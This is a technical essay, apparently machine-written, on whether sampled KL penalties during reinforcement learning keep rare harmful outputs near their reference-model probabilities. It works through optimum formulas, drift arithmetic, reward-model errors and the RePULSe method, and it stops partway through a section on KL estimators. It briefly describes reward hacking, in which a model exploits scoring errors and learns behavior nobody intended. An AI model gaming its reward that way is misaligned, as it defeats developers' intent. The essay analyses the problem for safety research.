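# Can sampled KL penalties keep rare harmful outputs near their base-model probabilities?

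## The penalty, the reference model and the meaning of a rare output

Developers use a KL penalty to limit how much a language model changes during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The penalty lowers the score by an amount that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier version of the model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

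Developers want a KL penalty because the score only approximates what they care about. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual problem, reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the scoring rule and learns something nobody intended. Staying close to the reference model keeps its outputs within the range where the scores are still accurate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) gives two more reasons for the penalty: the model's language can degrade, and it can forget skills it had before.

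Those are problems with common behavior. It is less clear whether the penalty also restrains very rare behavior, because developers estimate the penalty from answers the model writes during training. If a harmful answer almost never appears in those samples, the penalty almost never applies to it directly.

### From next tokens to events

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

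$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The last token is an end-of-text symbol. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that the probabilities of all finite answers add up to one only if the model is certain to produce that symbol eventually. The formula that turns the network's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every possible answer has a nonzero probability, however absurd or dangerous.

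This makes "rare output" a slippery phrase. Take an unremarkable answer of 200 tokens, each of which had a 90 percent chance of coming next (an illustrative figure). Its probability is $0.9^{200}$, or about seven in ten billion. By that measure nearly everything a model writes is rare. The useful quantity is the probability of an event, meaning a class of outputs such as all harmful answers to a given prompt:

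$$\pi(E\mid x)=\sum_{y\in E}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) work with this same quantity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They use a language model to judge which outputs count as harmful.

The sum has too many terms to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) reports an exact calculation for a small model restricted to two tokens of output. That calculation took roughly 50,000 evaluations of the model, and a third token would have multiplied the work by about 50,000.

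The running example is an invented harmful event $E$ that has probability one in a million under the reference model on one fixed prompt. For instance, the model might nearly always refuse but open as if to comply once in 100,000 tries, with one in ten of those openings leading to a harmful answer. The drift ratio is the event's probability after training divided by its probability under the reference model. A drift ratio of 1 means that training left the probability unchanged, and a drift ratio of 50 means that it rose to one in 20,000.

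### What the objective averages over

Write $\pi$ for the model under training and $\pi_0$ for the reference model. The standard objective, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents it, is expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence. Written out for a set of training prompts, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

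where

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, the score an answer receives, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The logarithm inside the sum is the log-ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the trained model gives an output three times the probability that the reference model does, the log-ratio is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 nats. If it gives the output a third of the probability, the log-ratio is about −1.1 nats. Single log-ratios can be negative, but their weighted average cannot, and it is zero only when the two models give every output the same probability.

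The KL penalty weights each log-ratio by $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability that the *trained* model now gives to the output. These weights matter most for rare outputs. The penalty averages how much more probable the current model's answers to the training prompts have become.

Nobody can evaluate the sum over all answers, for the reason already given. An average over the model's own answers is easy to estimate, though. The model writes some complete outputs, called rollouts. Both models then score each rollout, which is cheap once the text exists, and the training code averages the log-ratios. Outputs that the model favors show up more often, so the sampling does the weighting by itself. The result is a sampled KL penalty. (Training code uses several versions of this estimate, which differ in ways that matter later.)

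The divergence between whole outputs can also be computed token by token, because it equals the expected sum, along an output, of the divergences between next-token distributions (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*). The expectation is still taken over partial answers that the trained model reaches. With five rollouts per prompt, a typical number and the one Shah and colleagues used, the chance that at least one lands in $E$ in the running example is about five in a million.

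### Two directions of KL

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two models determines which changes make the divergence large. The training penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, usually called reverse KL. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference model's outputs.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. In one case the reference model gives B a probability of one in a million and training raises it to one half. In the other case B starts at one half and training cuts it to one in a million.

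| Change in the probability of B (illustrative) | Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$ | Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| From one in a million to one half | 6.21 nats | 0.69 nats |
| From one half to one in a million | 0.69 nats | 6.21 nats |

In the first row, B's log-ratio is $\ln 500{,}000$, about 13.1. Reverse KL weights it by one half, because the trained model now answers B half the time. B therefore contributes 6.56, and the fall in A's probability subtracts 0.35. Forward KL weights the change in B by one in a million, so almost all of the forward KL comes from halving A's probability, which contributes $\ln 2$.

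So reverse KL penalizes the model heavily for starting to do something the reference model hardly ever did, and lightly for dropping something the reference model did often. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on unstable training runs, treats the light penalty as a defect, since it lets a model collapse onto a few of the reference model's habits. Forward KL, which swaps the two models' roles, has its own drawbacks. In the experiments of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), it worked less well than reverse KL for mathematical reasoning, probably because it kept the model's outputs more varied than was useful.

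Reverse KL looks like the right choice for preventing a harmful output from becoming common, and it leaves room for safety training. Suppose training removes an event of reference probability $p$ altogether and scales up everything else to fill the gap. Every surviving output then has the log-ratio $-\ln(1-p)$, so the whole divergence is $-\ln(1-p)$. In the running example this is about a millionth of a nat, whereas forward KL would be infinite. The rise in the first row of the table incurs a large penalty because B ends up in half of all answers. Even reverse KL gives a small weight to a rise that leaves the event rare, and much of the disagreement about the penalty concerns that case.

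### Which model serves as the reference

"Base model" usually means a model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large corpus. The reference model has usually been trained further. Lambert says it is most often an instruction-tuned model, which developers have already trained on example conversations, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues also treat the supervised fine-tuned model as the typical case. Staying near the "base model" therefore tends to mean staying near a model that already behaves like an assistant.

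The reference model can also change during training. The central proposal of *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is to keep resetting the reference to the most recent version of the trained model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also find this practice in the ProRL training recipe and in work by the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They argue that a penalty strong enough to hold the model near a fixed reference also keeps it away from the best answers, whereas resets allow the model to keep improving under a strong penalty. *ARMOR* similarly uses the best model found so far as its reference.

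Resetting the reference model changes what the penalty can guarantee about rare outputs, because the measured divergence starts again from zero after each reset while the drift ratios multiply. If ten successive stages each double the probability of $E$ (again an illustration), every stage shows a drift ratio of 2 against its own reference, but $E$ ends up 1,024 times as probable as it was at the start. An evaluator measuring drift therefore has to specify which model it is measured from.

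Some developers weaken the penalty or drop it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking the final answer to a math problem. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* technical report (2025) says that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. If rare outputs stay near their base-model probabilities in runs like these, the cause must be something other than a strong KL penalty.

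### Near the reference is not the same as safe

Even a KL penalty that worked perfectly would only preserve the reference model's behavior. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference model, a reverse KL constraint keeps it very unlikely. They worry, however, that the reference model is an imperfect imitation of people whom the developers trust, so a policy can stay close to the model without staying close to those people.

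Their proof fits the running example. Suppose the trusted person never gives the harmful answer, the reference model gives it with probability one in a million, and the trained model is identical to the reference model. The trained model's divergence from the reference model is then zero, but its divergence from the trusted person is infinite because it sometimes gives an answer the person never gives. The rate of harm is still only one in a million despite the infinite divergence, but no setting of $\beta$ will lower it.

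Developers often want training to make harmful outputs less likely. Zhao and colleagues treat reducing undesirable outputs as a main purpose of this kind of training, and they designed their method to push the probability of such outputs lower than standard reinforcement learning does. For that purpose, a drift ratio of 1 on a harmful event is a failure. A drift ratio is also of little use for judging safety without a measurement of the reference rate it multiplies. Over a billion queries, a reference rate of one in a thousand with no drift gives a million harmful answers, while a rate of one in a billion that has grown a hundredfold gives a hundred.

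### One in a million at deployment scale

If each query independently has probability $p$ of a harmful answer, then $n$ queries produce $np$ harmful answers on average, and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in a million and a million queries a day, the average is one harmful answer a day. Angell and colleagues use the same figures. The chance of at least one on a given day is about 63 percent, since some days have two or three and more than a third have none.

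A billion queries a day is a realistic load for a large chatbot service; Angell and colleagues put current use in the billions. No service receives the same prompt a billion times, so $p$ becomes the average probability over all the prompts it receives, and the expected count is still $np$. The table shows how drift affects the running example.

| Drift ratio (illustrative) | Probability per query | Expected harmful answers per day, 1 million queries | Expected harmful answers per day, 1 billion queries |
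|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A tester who samples the prompt a hundred times would most likely see no harmful answer in any of these rows. Even in the last row, the chance of seeing one is about 10 percent. Users would notice the difference between the rows long before this tester did. Larger samples do turn up harmful answers from models that look safe on a single try.

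There are three views on whether a sampled KL penalty keeps such an event near its reference probability. The optimistic view is that the penalty preserves the tail, meaning the outputs and events with very low probability, because reverse KL penalizes adopting behavior the reference model rarely showed, and training on the model's own rollouts tends to leave everything else unchanged. Skeptics reply that the penalty acts directly only on sampled outputs. Zhao and colleagues make the same observation about reward, noting that a low-reward output has its probability "directly reduced only if it is actually sampled". The probability of an output that never appears can change only through indirect updates, the side effects of training on other outputs. The third view is that even with perfect sampling, an exactly enforced KL limit is too loose, because a limit wide enough for useful learning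 also lets a rare event become many times more common. Cohen and colleagues develop this view furthest, arguing that a model can get close to maximal reward, by means its designers would reject, while diverging only slightly from a reference model that imitates people.

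## The case that the penalty holds rare outputs in place

For any fixed prompt, the penalized objective has exactly one best solution, given by a formula that determines the probability of every possible answer, including answers that never appeared in a rollout. If training gets close enough to that solution, the shortage of harmful rollouts may not matter.

### The exact optimum

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

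$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that $\pi^*$ is the best solution, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Now substitute this into the objective for any candidate model $\pi$. The reference probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

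The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every candidate. The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains the same proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

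Dividing by $\pi_0(y)$ gives the drift ratio of every output:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how often training sampled $y$. Outputs with equal rewards have equal drift ratios, so they keep their relative odds. The drift ratio of an event is the average of its outputs' drift ratios, weighted by their reference probabilities.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. With the penalty, a type of answer that starts at one in a million reaches even odds only if its reward exceeds that of the other answers by $\beta\ln 10^6$, or about $13.8\beta$.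 At $\beta=0.1$ that is a lead of 1.38, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Limits on how far an output can rise

Let $\bar r$ be the reference model's mean reward on the prompt. Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. (For rewards of 0 and 1 with equal chances and $\beta=1$, the average of the exponentials is 1.86 and the exponential of the average is 1.65.) Applied to $Z$, it gives

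$$Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]\;\ge\;e^{\bar r/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\le e^{(r(y)-\bar r)/\beta}$$

If $r(y)\le\bar r$, the exponent is at most zero, so the drift ratio is at most 1. An output that scores no better than the reference model's average therefore ends at or below its reference probability, at any penalty strength. This is the strongest result in the penalty's favor, since a sensible reward gives harmful answers low scores.

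For an event, the result requires every output in it to score at or below the mean. A low average score is not enough. For example, suppose half of $E$, by reference probability, scores 0, the other half scores 1, and all other answers score 0.6. The average in $E$ is below the mean, yet at $\beta=0.1$ the event becomes about 27 times as probable, because the high-scoring half becomes so much more probable.

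For outputs that score above the mean, the same inequality sets an upper limit of $e^{(r_{\max}-\bar r)/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is highest when the mean is near 0, reaching about 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. With a mean of 0.5, the limit at $\beta=0.1$ drops to about 148.

Another limit holds for every $\beta$. Let $s$ be the probability that the reference model's answer scores at least as high as $y$. Those answers contribute at least $s\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ to $Z$, so the drift ratio of $y$ is at most $1/s$. If a tenth of the reference model's answers score at least as high as a harmful answer, that answer can become at most ten times as probable. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, $s$ for a right answer is the reference model's success rate.

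This second limit matters because developers often use very small penalties. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) trained models on math with $\beta$ at 0.001 or 0.0001. At these values the exponential limit is enormous, but on a problem that the reference model already solves half the time, the second limit still prevents any answer from more than doubling in probability at the optimum.

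Cho and colleagues also give the most developed version of the argument for safety. They group answers by the path the model takes through its tokens, and treat each path as having a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe. At the optimum, the change in the overall safety rate is then no larger than

$$\frac{\big|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(\text{safety},\,e^{\text{success}/\beta})\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\text{success}/\beta}\big]}$$

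If safety is statistically independent of success, the covariance is zero and the safety rate does not change. Independence is plausible for a reward that only checks math answers.

They then compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful prompts. After reinforcement learning on math or code, the share of answers judged harmful was 3.2 percentage points lower on average. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from an outside source, it was about 25 points higher. The harmful share did rise in some cases after reinforcement learning. On the largest set, of 1,000 prompts, it went from 9.9 to 15.7 percent for one 32-billion-parameter model. These failures are also common, and a test of this size could not detect a hundredfold change in the rate of a one-in-a-million event.

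### Why training might behave like the formula

One argument is that the penalty rules out outputs that are impossible under the reference model. Giving such an output any probability makes the penalty infinite, and no reward can make up for that. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that even in the limit where the penalty vanishes, the optimum maximizes reward only over outputs the reference model could produce. But language models never assign an output exactly zero probability, so in practice the penalty is finite and grows with the logarithm of the output's rarity.

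Cohen and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is still better than the alternatives. They compare KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Suppose, for illustration, that one event rises from one in a billion to 1 percent and another from 50 to 51 percent. Total variation is 0.01 in both cases. Reverse KL is about 0.15 nats in the first case and 0.0002 in the second, so it penalizes the new behavior about 750 times as heavily as the increase in the common one.

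The case for unsampled outputs also relies on shared parameters. A language model uses the same weights to produce every answer, so when training lowers the probability of one harmful answer, it changes weights that similar answers also depend on. Zhao and colleagues name this as one of two ways in which an unsampled bad output can become less likely. The other is that probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of good answers lowers the total for the rest. In the running example, training that strengthens refusals on many harmful prompts should also make the rare compliant opening rarer. But shared weights can spread harmful changes as easily as helpful ones, so this argument needs evidence about whether indirect updates usually make bad outputs more or less likely.

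The best-known evidence compares reinforcement learning, which is "on-policy" because the model trains on its own rollouts, with supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on math, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method to compare forgetting at the same new-task accuracy. They used six general benchmarks to measure forgetting in the language models. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in math.

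To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and clothing images, then retrained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. They collected about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints per method. Forward KL from the original network, measured on the new task, accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and reverse KL for 93 percent. The fit was looser in the language models, at 71 percent. They also built a set of labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on how far the model moves, regardless of the training algorithm.

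They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning converges to whichever always-succeeding distribution is closest in KL to the starting model. If the model can represent every distribution, this is the starting model restricted to its successful answers, each with a drift ratio of $1/s$. This result matches the limit of the optimum formula as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

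*RL's Razor* is weaker evidence for the KL penalty than it first appears, because its language-model and robot runs had no explicit penalty. If rare outputs stayed near their base-model probabilities in those runs, the cause was on-policy training. The benchmarks also test common skills, and forward KL, the best predictor of forgetting, barely changes when a rare event becomes more likely.

Researchers disagree about whether on-policy data causes the lower forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes it to on-policy data, and found that refreshing the data once per pass through the training set gave part of the benefit. Two studies from late 2026 point instead to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to match larger ones and varied only which model wrote the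 training text, the direction of KL and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whether or not the model trained on its own text.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reached a similar conclusion using benchmarks that included refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. On a tool-use task, gentler settings for supervised fine-tuning reduced the gain in new skill by about 1 point and preserved about 9 points of old skills. But the on-policy method they tested tolerated a wider range of settings, and on bar-exam questions it still performed better after tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) further complicates the explanation, reporting a reinforcement-learning model that retained more than its supervised counterpart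 despite a larger KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse even on the prompts it trains on. In the math runs of *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), models kept improving on some training prompts while getting worse on others, and the share of problems they could solve at least once in 32 tries fell. So on-policy training probably makes large shifts less likely, but it does not keep every output near its starting probability.

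### What the argument assumes

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the objective covers only the training prompts. Most prompts a deployed model receives are outside that set. The objective has no reward or penalty term for them, so the optimum doesn't determine the probability of a harmful event on those prompts. Training affects that probability only through the shared parameters.

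On the training prompts, training has to reach the optimum. A model's shortfall in the objective equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, by the identity derived above, which *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states in terms of regret. A small shortfall does keep the model close to $\pi^*$ on average, but the probability of a rare event can still be far from its value under $\pi^*$. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the event has probability one in a million under $\pi^*$ and one in 10,000 under the trained model, and everything else matches. At $\beta=0.1$ the shortfall is about 0.00004, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. No developer would notice a shortfall that small in a training curve, even though the event is a hundred times more probable than it is under $\pi^*$.

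Many runs also stop long before they converge. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. A model whose training stops early may well be closer to the base model than the optimum is, but the proof about low-scoring outputs doesn't apply to it.

The model must also be able to represent the optimum. Korbak and colleagues warn that a given network may be unable to produce the posterior. Training can then at best approach the closest distribution the network can produce, and an error on a rare output adds very little to the distance. The convergence proof in *RL's Razor* has the same gap, since it requires a geometric property that real networks generally lack.

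The assumption most likely to cause serious harm is that the reward is correct on outputs nobody sampled. In training on human preferences, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists extreme scores on unfamiliar outputs among the standard failures of reward models. Staying near the reference model guards against this for typical answers, but a one-in-a-million answer is unlikely to have been in the reward model's training data.

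Reward errors can also spread beyond the data that caused them. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers trained reward models on pairs of answers with the labels reversed, so that harmful advice counted as better. The reward models then favored harmful answers to general questions outside their training data. Because the researchers introduced the error deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often real reward models have one.

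In this version of the running example, the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful answers 1 instead of 0. Every ordinary answer scores 0.5.

| $\beta$ (illustrative) | Drift ratio if harmful answers correctly score 0 | Drift ratio if they wrongly score 1 | Final probability with the wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 1 in 607,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 148 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 0.05 | 0.000045 | 21,600 | 1 in 46 |

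At $\beta=0.1$ and a billion queries a day, the wrong score raises the number of harmful answers from about seven a day to about 148,000. The limit of $1/s$ gives no protection, because almost none of the reference model's outputs score as high as the harmful answers, so $1/s$ is a million. In every row, the penalty works as designed by trading divergence for reward at the rate set by $\beta$, but the reward is wrong. Reward errors with heavy tails, where a few outputs have enormous scores, make the problem worse.

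A wrongly scored answer's probability may still stay low if training never samples it, because a rollout's reward directly affects training only after the rollout is sampled. The formula doesn't support this argument, though, because it describes training that responds to every output's reward and penalty, whether or not the output is sampled.

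## The case that the penalty acts only where rollouts go

The formula for the optimum gives the probability an output should end up with, but not how strongly training pulls the output toward it. For rare outputs, that pull is very weak. Zhao and colleagues observe that as training makes bad outputs rarer, fewer updates act on them directly. The KL penalty works through the same updates, so it has the same problem.

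### A restoring force that fades

Treat the answers to one prompt as a choice between two groups, those in the event $E$ and all the others. The event has probability $p$ under the trained model and $\varepsilon$ under the reference model. Assume for simplicity that training changes only the split between the groups and leaves the relative odds within each group at their reference values. The objective for this prompt then depends on $p$ alone:

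$$J(p)=p\,r_E+(1-p)\,r_O-\beta\Big[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\Big]$$

Here $r_E$ and $r_O$ are the average rewards inside and outside the event. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dp}=(r_E-r_O)-\beta\Big[\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}-\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\Big]$$

A network doesn't adjust probabilities directly, though. Training adjusts its internal scores, and those shift the log-odds, $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since $dp/dz=p(1-p)$, the gradient on the log-odds is

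$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)\Big[(r_E-r_O)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}-\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\Big)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets grows as the event becomes more likely, as the optimistic view holds, but $p(1-p)$ multiplies it, and for a rare event that factor is roughly $p$. At $\beta=0.1$, an event whose probability rises tenfold from 5 to 50 percent meets a restoring force of about 0.074. A tenfold rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 meets a force of about 0.0000023, which is 32,000 times weaker.

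This is the exact gradient, so the weakness isn't a sampling error. With sampling, a rollout that lands in $E$ produces a full-sized push of about $\beta\ln(p/\varepsilon)$, but on average only one rollout in $1/p$ lands there, and until one does, almost nothing acts on $E$ directly.

Indirect updates need not shrink in the same way. When training changes the weights to improve common answers, the log-odds of $E$ shift by an amount that depends on how much the network's computations for the two kinds of answer overlap. That overlap can be large even if $p$ is tiny. As an illustration, give the running example a constant upward push of $10^{-5}$, in the same units as the gradient above, with no reward gap and $\beta=0.1$. The event stops rising when the restoring force equals the push:

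$$0.1\;p\,\ln\frac{p}{10^{-6}}\approx 10^{-5}$$

The solution is $p\approx 3\times10^{-5}$, a thirtyfold drift. The push is very small, equal to the direct gradient on an event with probability 1/2 and a reward advantage of 0.00004.

| $\beta$ (illustrative) | Drift ratio at balance, no reward gap | Drift ratio at balance if harmful answers score 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 13 |
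| 0.01 | 190 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 1,400 | 20 |

At the small KL penalties common in math training, a correct reward keeps harmful outputs rare almost entirely on its own. But the reward depends on the same rare rollouts as the penalty, and a reward that only checks math answers may not distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

Training may also end before the push and the penalty balance. In these units, a behavior at even odds with a reward advantage of 1 moves 25,000 times as fast as the assumed push, so training could easily finish before the event has drifted thirtyfold. In that case, the penalty would have done little to limit the drift. Even at a drift ratio of 10, the restoring force is less than a quarter of the push, so up to that point the event's probability rises almost as if there were no penalty.

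The weak point of the illustration is its assumption of a constant upward push on the rare answers. A real push could be downward, or could fade as the probabilities of the common answers stabilize. The penalty on common answers also changes the shared weights, which could move the rare answers back toward their base-model probabilities too. The algebra shows only that the penalty's direct effect on rare answers is too weak to correct an indirect push, if one exists.

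### The same event in a batch average

A developer who monitors the measured KL wouldn't notice the drift either. Suppose the event's probability rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. The event then adds $10^{-4}\times\ln 100$, or about 0.00046 nats, to the KL. (The slight fall in the probability of everything else subtracts about 0.0001.) If the log-ratios of single rollouts have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10,000 rollouts has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.03$ nats, about 65 times what the event adds. Reducing the standard error to 0.00046 nats would take about 42 million rollouts.

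On average, one of the 10,000 rollouts falls in the event, and 37 percent of such batches contain none. A rollout that does has a log-ratio of only about 4.6, which doesn't stand out when the typical spread is 3, though a judge reading the text might still catch it.

### What happens when training goes looking for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues tested their argument by comparing standard reinforcement learning with RePULSe, a method that deliberately samples low-reward outputs. It trains a second model, the proposal, to write answers that the reward model scores badly. The distribution it aims for is

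$$\sigma(y)\propto \pi(y)\,e^{-c\,r(y)}$$

where a larger $c$ puts more weight on low rewards. At each step the proposal writes several answers, and the training code weights each one by its probability under $\sigma$ relative to its probability under the proposal. This reweighting is importance sampling, and it corrects for the proposal's imperfect match to $\sigma$. The code then lowers the main model's log-probability on the weighted answers, alongside an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.

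In the two-group simplification, the extra update changes the event's log-odds by $-\alpha\,(\sigma(E)-p)$, where $\alpha$ is its strength. This change doesn't shrink to zero as $p$ does. If the event makes up half of $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ is 0.1, which is within the range that worked best for Zhao and colleagues, the change is about −0.05. At a probability of one in 100,000, that is about 20,000 times the KL restoring force in the running example.

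In their cleanest test, the one with exact probabilities mentioned earlier, the small model DistilGPT2 wrote at most two tokens after the prompt "This man is a". A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and any output containing a token from a short list, mostly swear words, counted as bad. Standard algorithms cut the total probability of bad outputs quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

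Those runs had no KL penalty, but adding one with $\beta$ at 0.1 or 1 gave essentially the same results. At $\beta=10$, RePULSe still reached lower bad-output probabilities than a comparison method that subtracted extra reward from bad outputs only when the main model sampled them. On a single prompt, RePULSe with the main model as its own proposal would on average be equivalent to this change in reward, so the main difference between the two methods is the learned proposal.

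Two larger tests trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and included KL penalties from the start.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| $\beta$ | 0.2 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 10,000 held-out prompts, 5 answers each | 2,500 held-out prompts, 4 answers each |
| Training runs per point | 10 | 5 |

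In both settings, Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as bad if the reward model scored it below a threshold. They set the threshold so that most answers below it were egregious. RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between avoiding bad answers and achieving a high average return (reward minus the KL penalty), at least where bad answers were already uncommon. It also appeared to resist an automated attack that appends a ten-token suffix to a prompt, though that test covered only ten prompts.

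These experiments support part of the skeptical case by showing that standard training loses its effect on bad outputs once it has made them rare. But they don't show a bad output rising above its reference probability, which matters most for the question here. The larger tests also don't reach very rare events. Zhao and colleagues also reported the average return on the worst 0.01 percent of answers in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3 percent in the larger one, choosing those cutoffs to match their definition of a bad answer. That suggests bad-answer rates of around one in 10,000 and three in 1,000, far above one in a million.

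RePULSe roughly doubles the computation per step, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates as the standard methods for a fair comparison. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, it fell well behind standard methods that had the full number of updates. They expect the proposal to have more trouble when the starting model rarely produces bad outputs, because it then gets little signal to learn from. The proposal is also a model trained to be harmful, which somebody could steal or leak. RePULSe also depends on the reward model giving bad answers low scores. If the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful answer a high score, as in the previous section's example, the proposal is not trained to produce it.

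### Three estimators, and which KL they minimize

So far the algebra has assumed that training code follows the gradient of the KL penalty. Much of it doesn't. The usual estimators start from the ratio $w=\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled output:

$$k_1=-\ln w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\ln w$$

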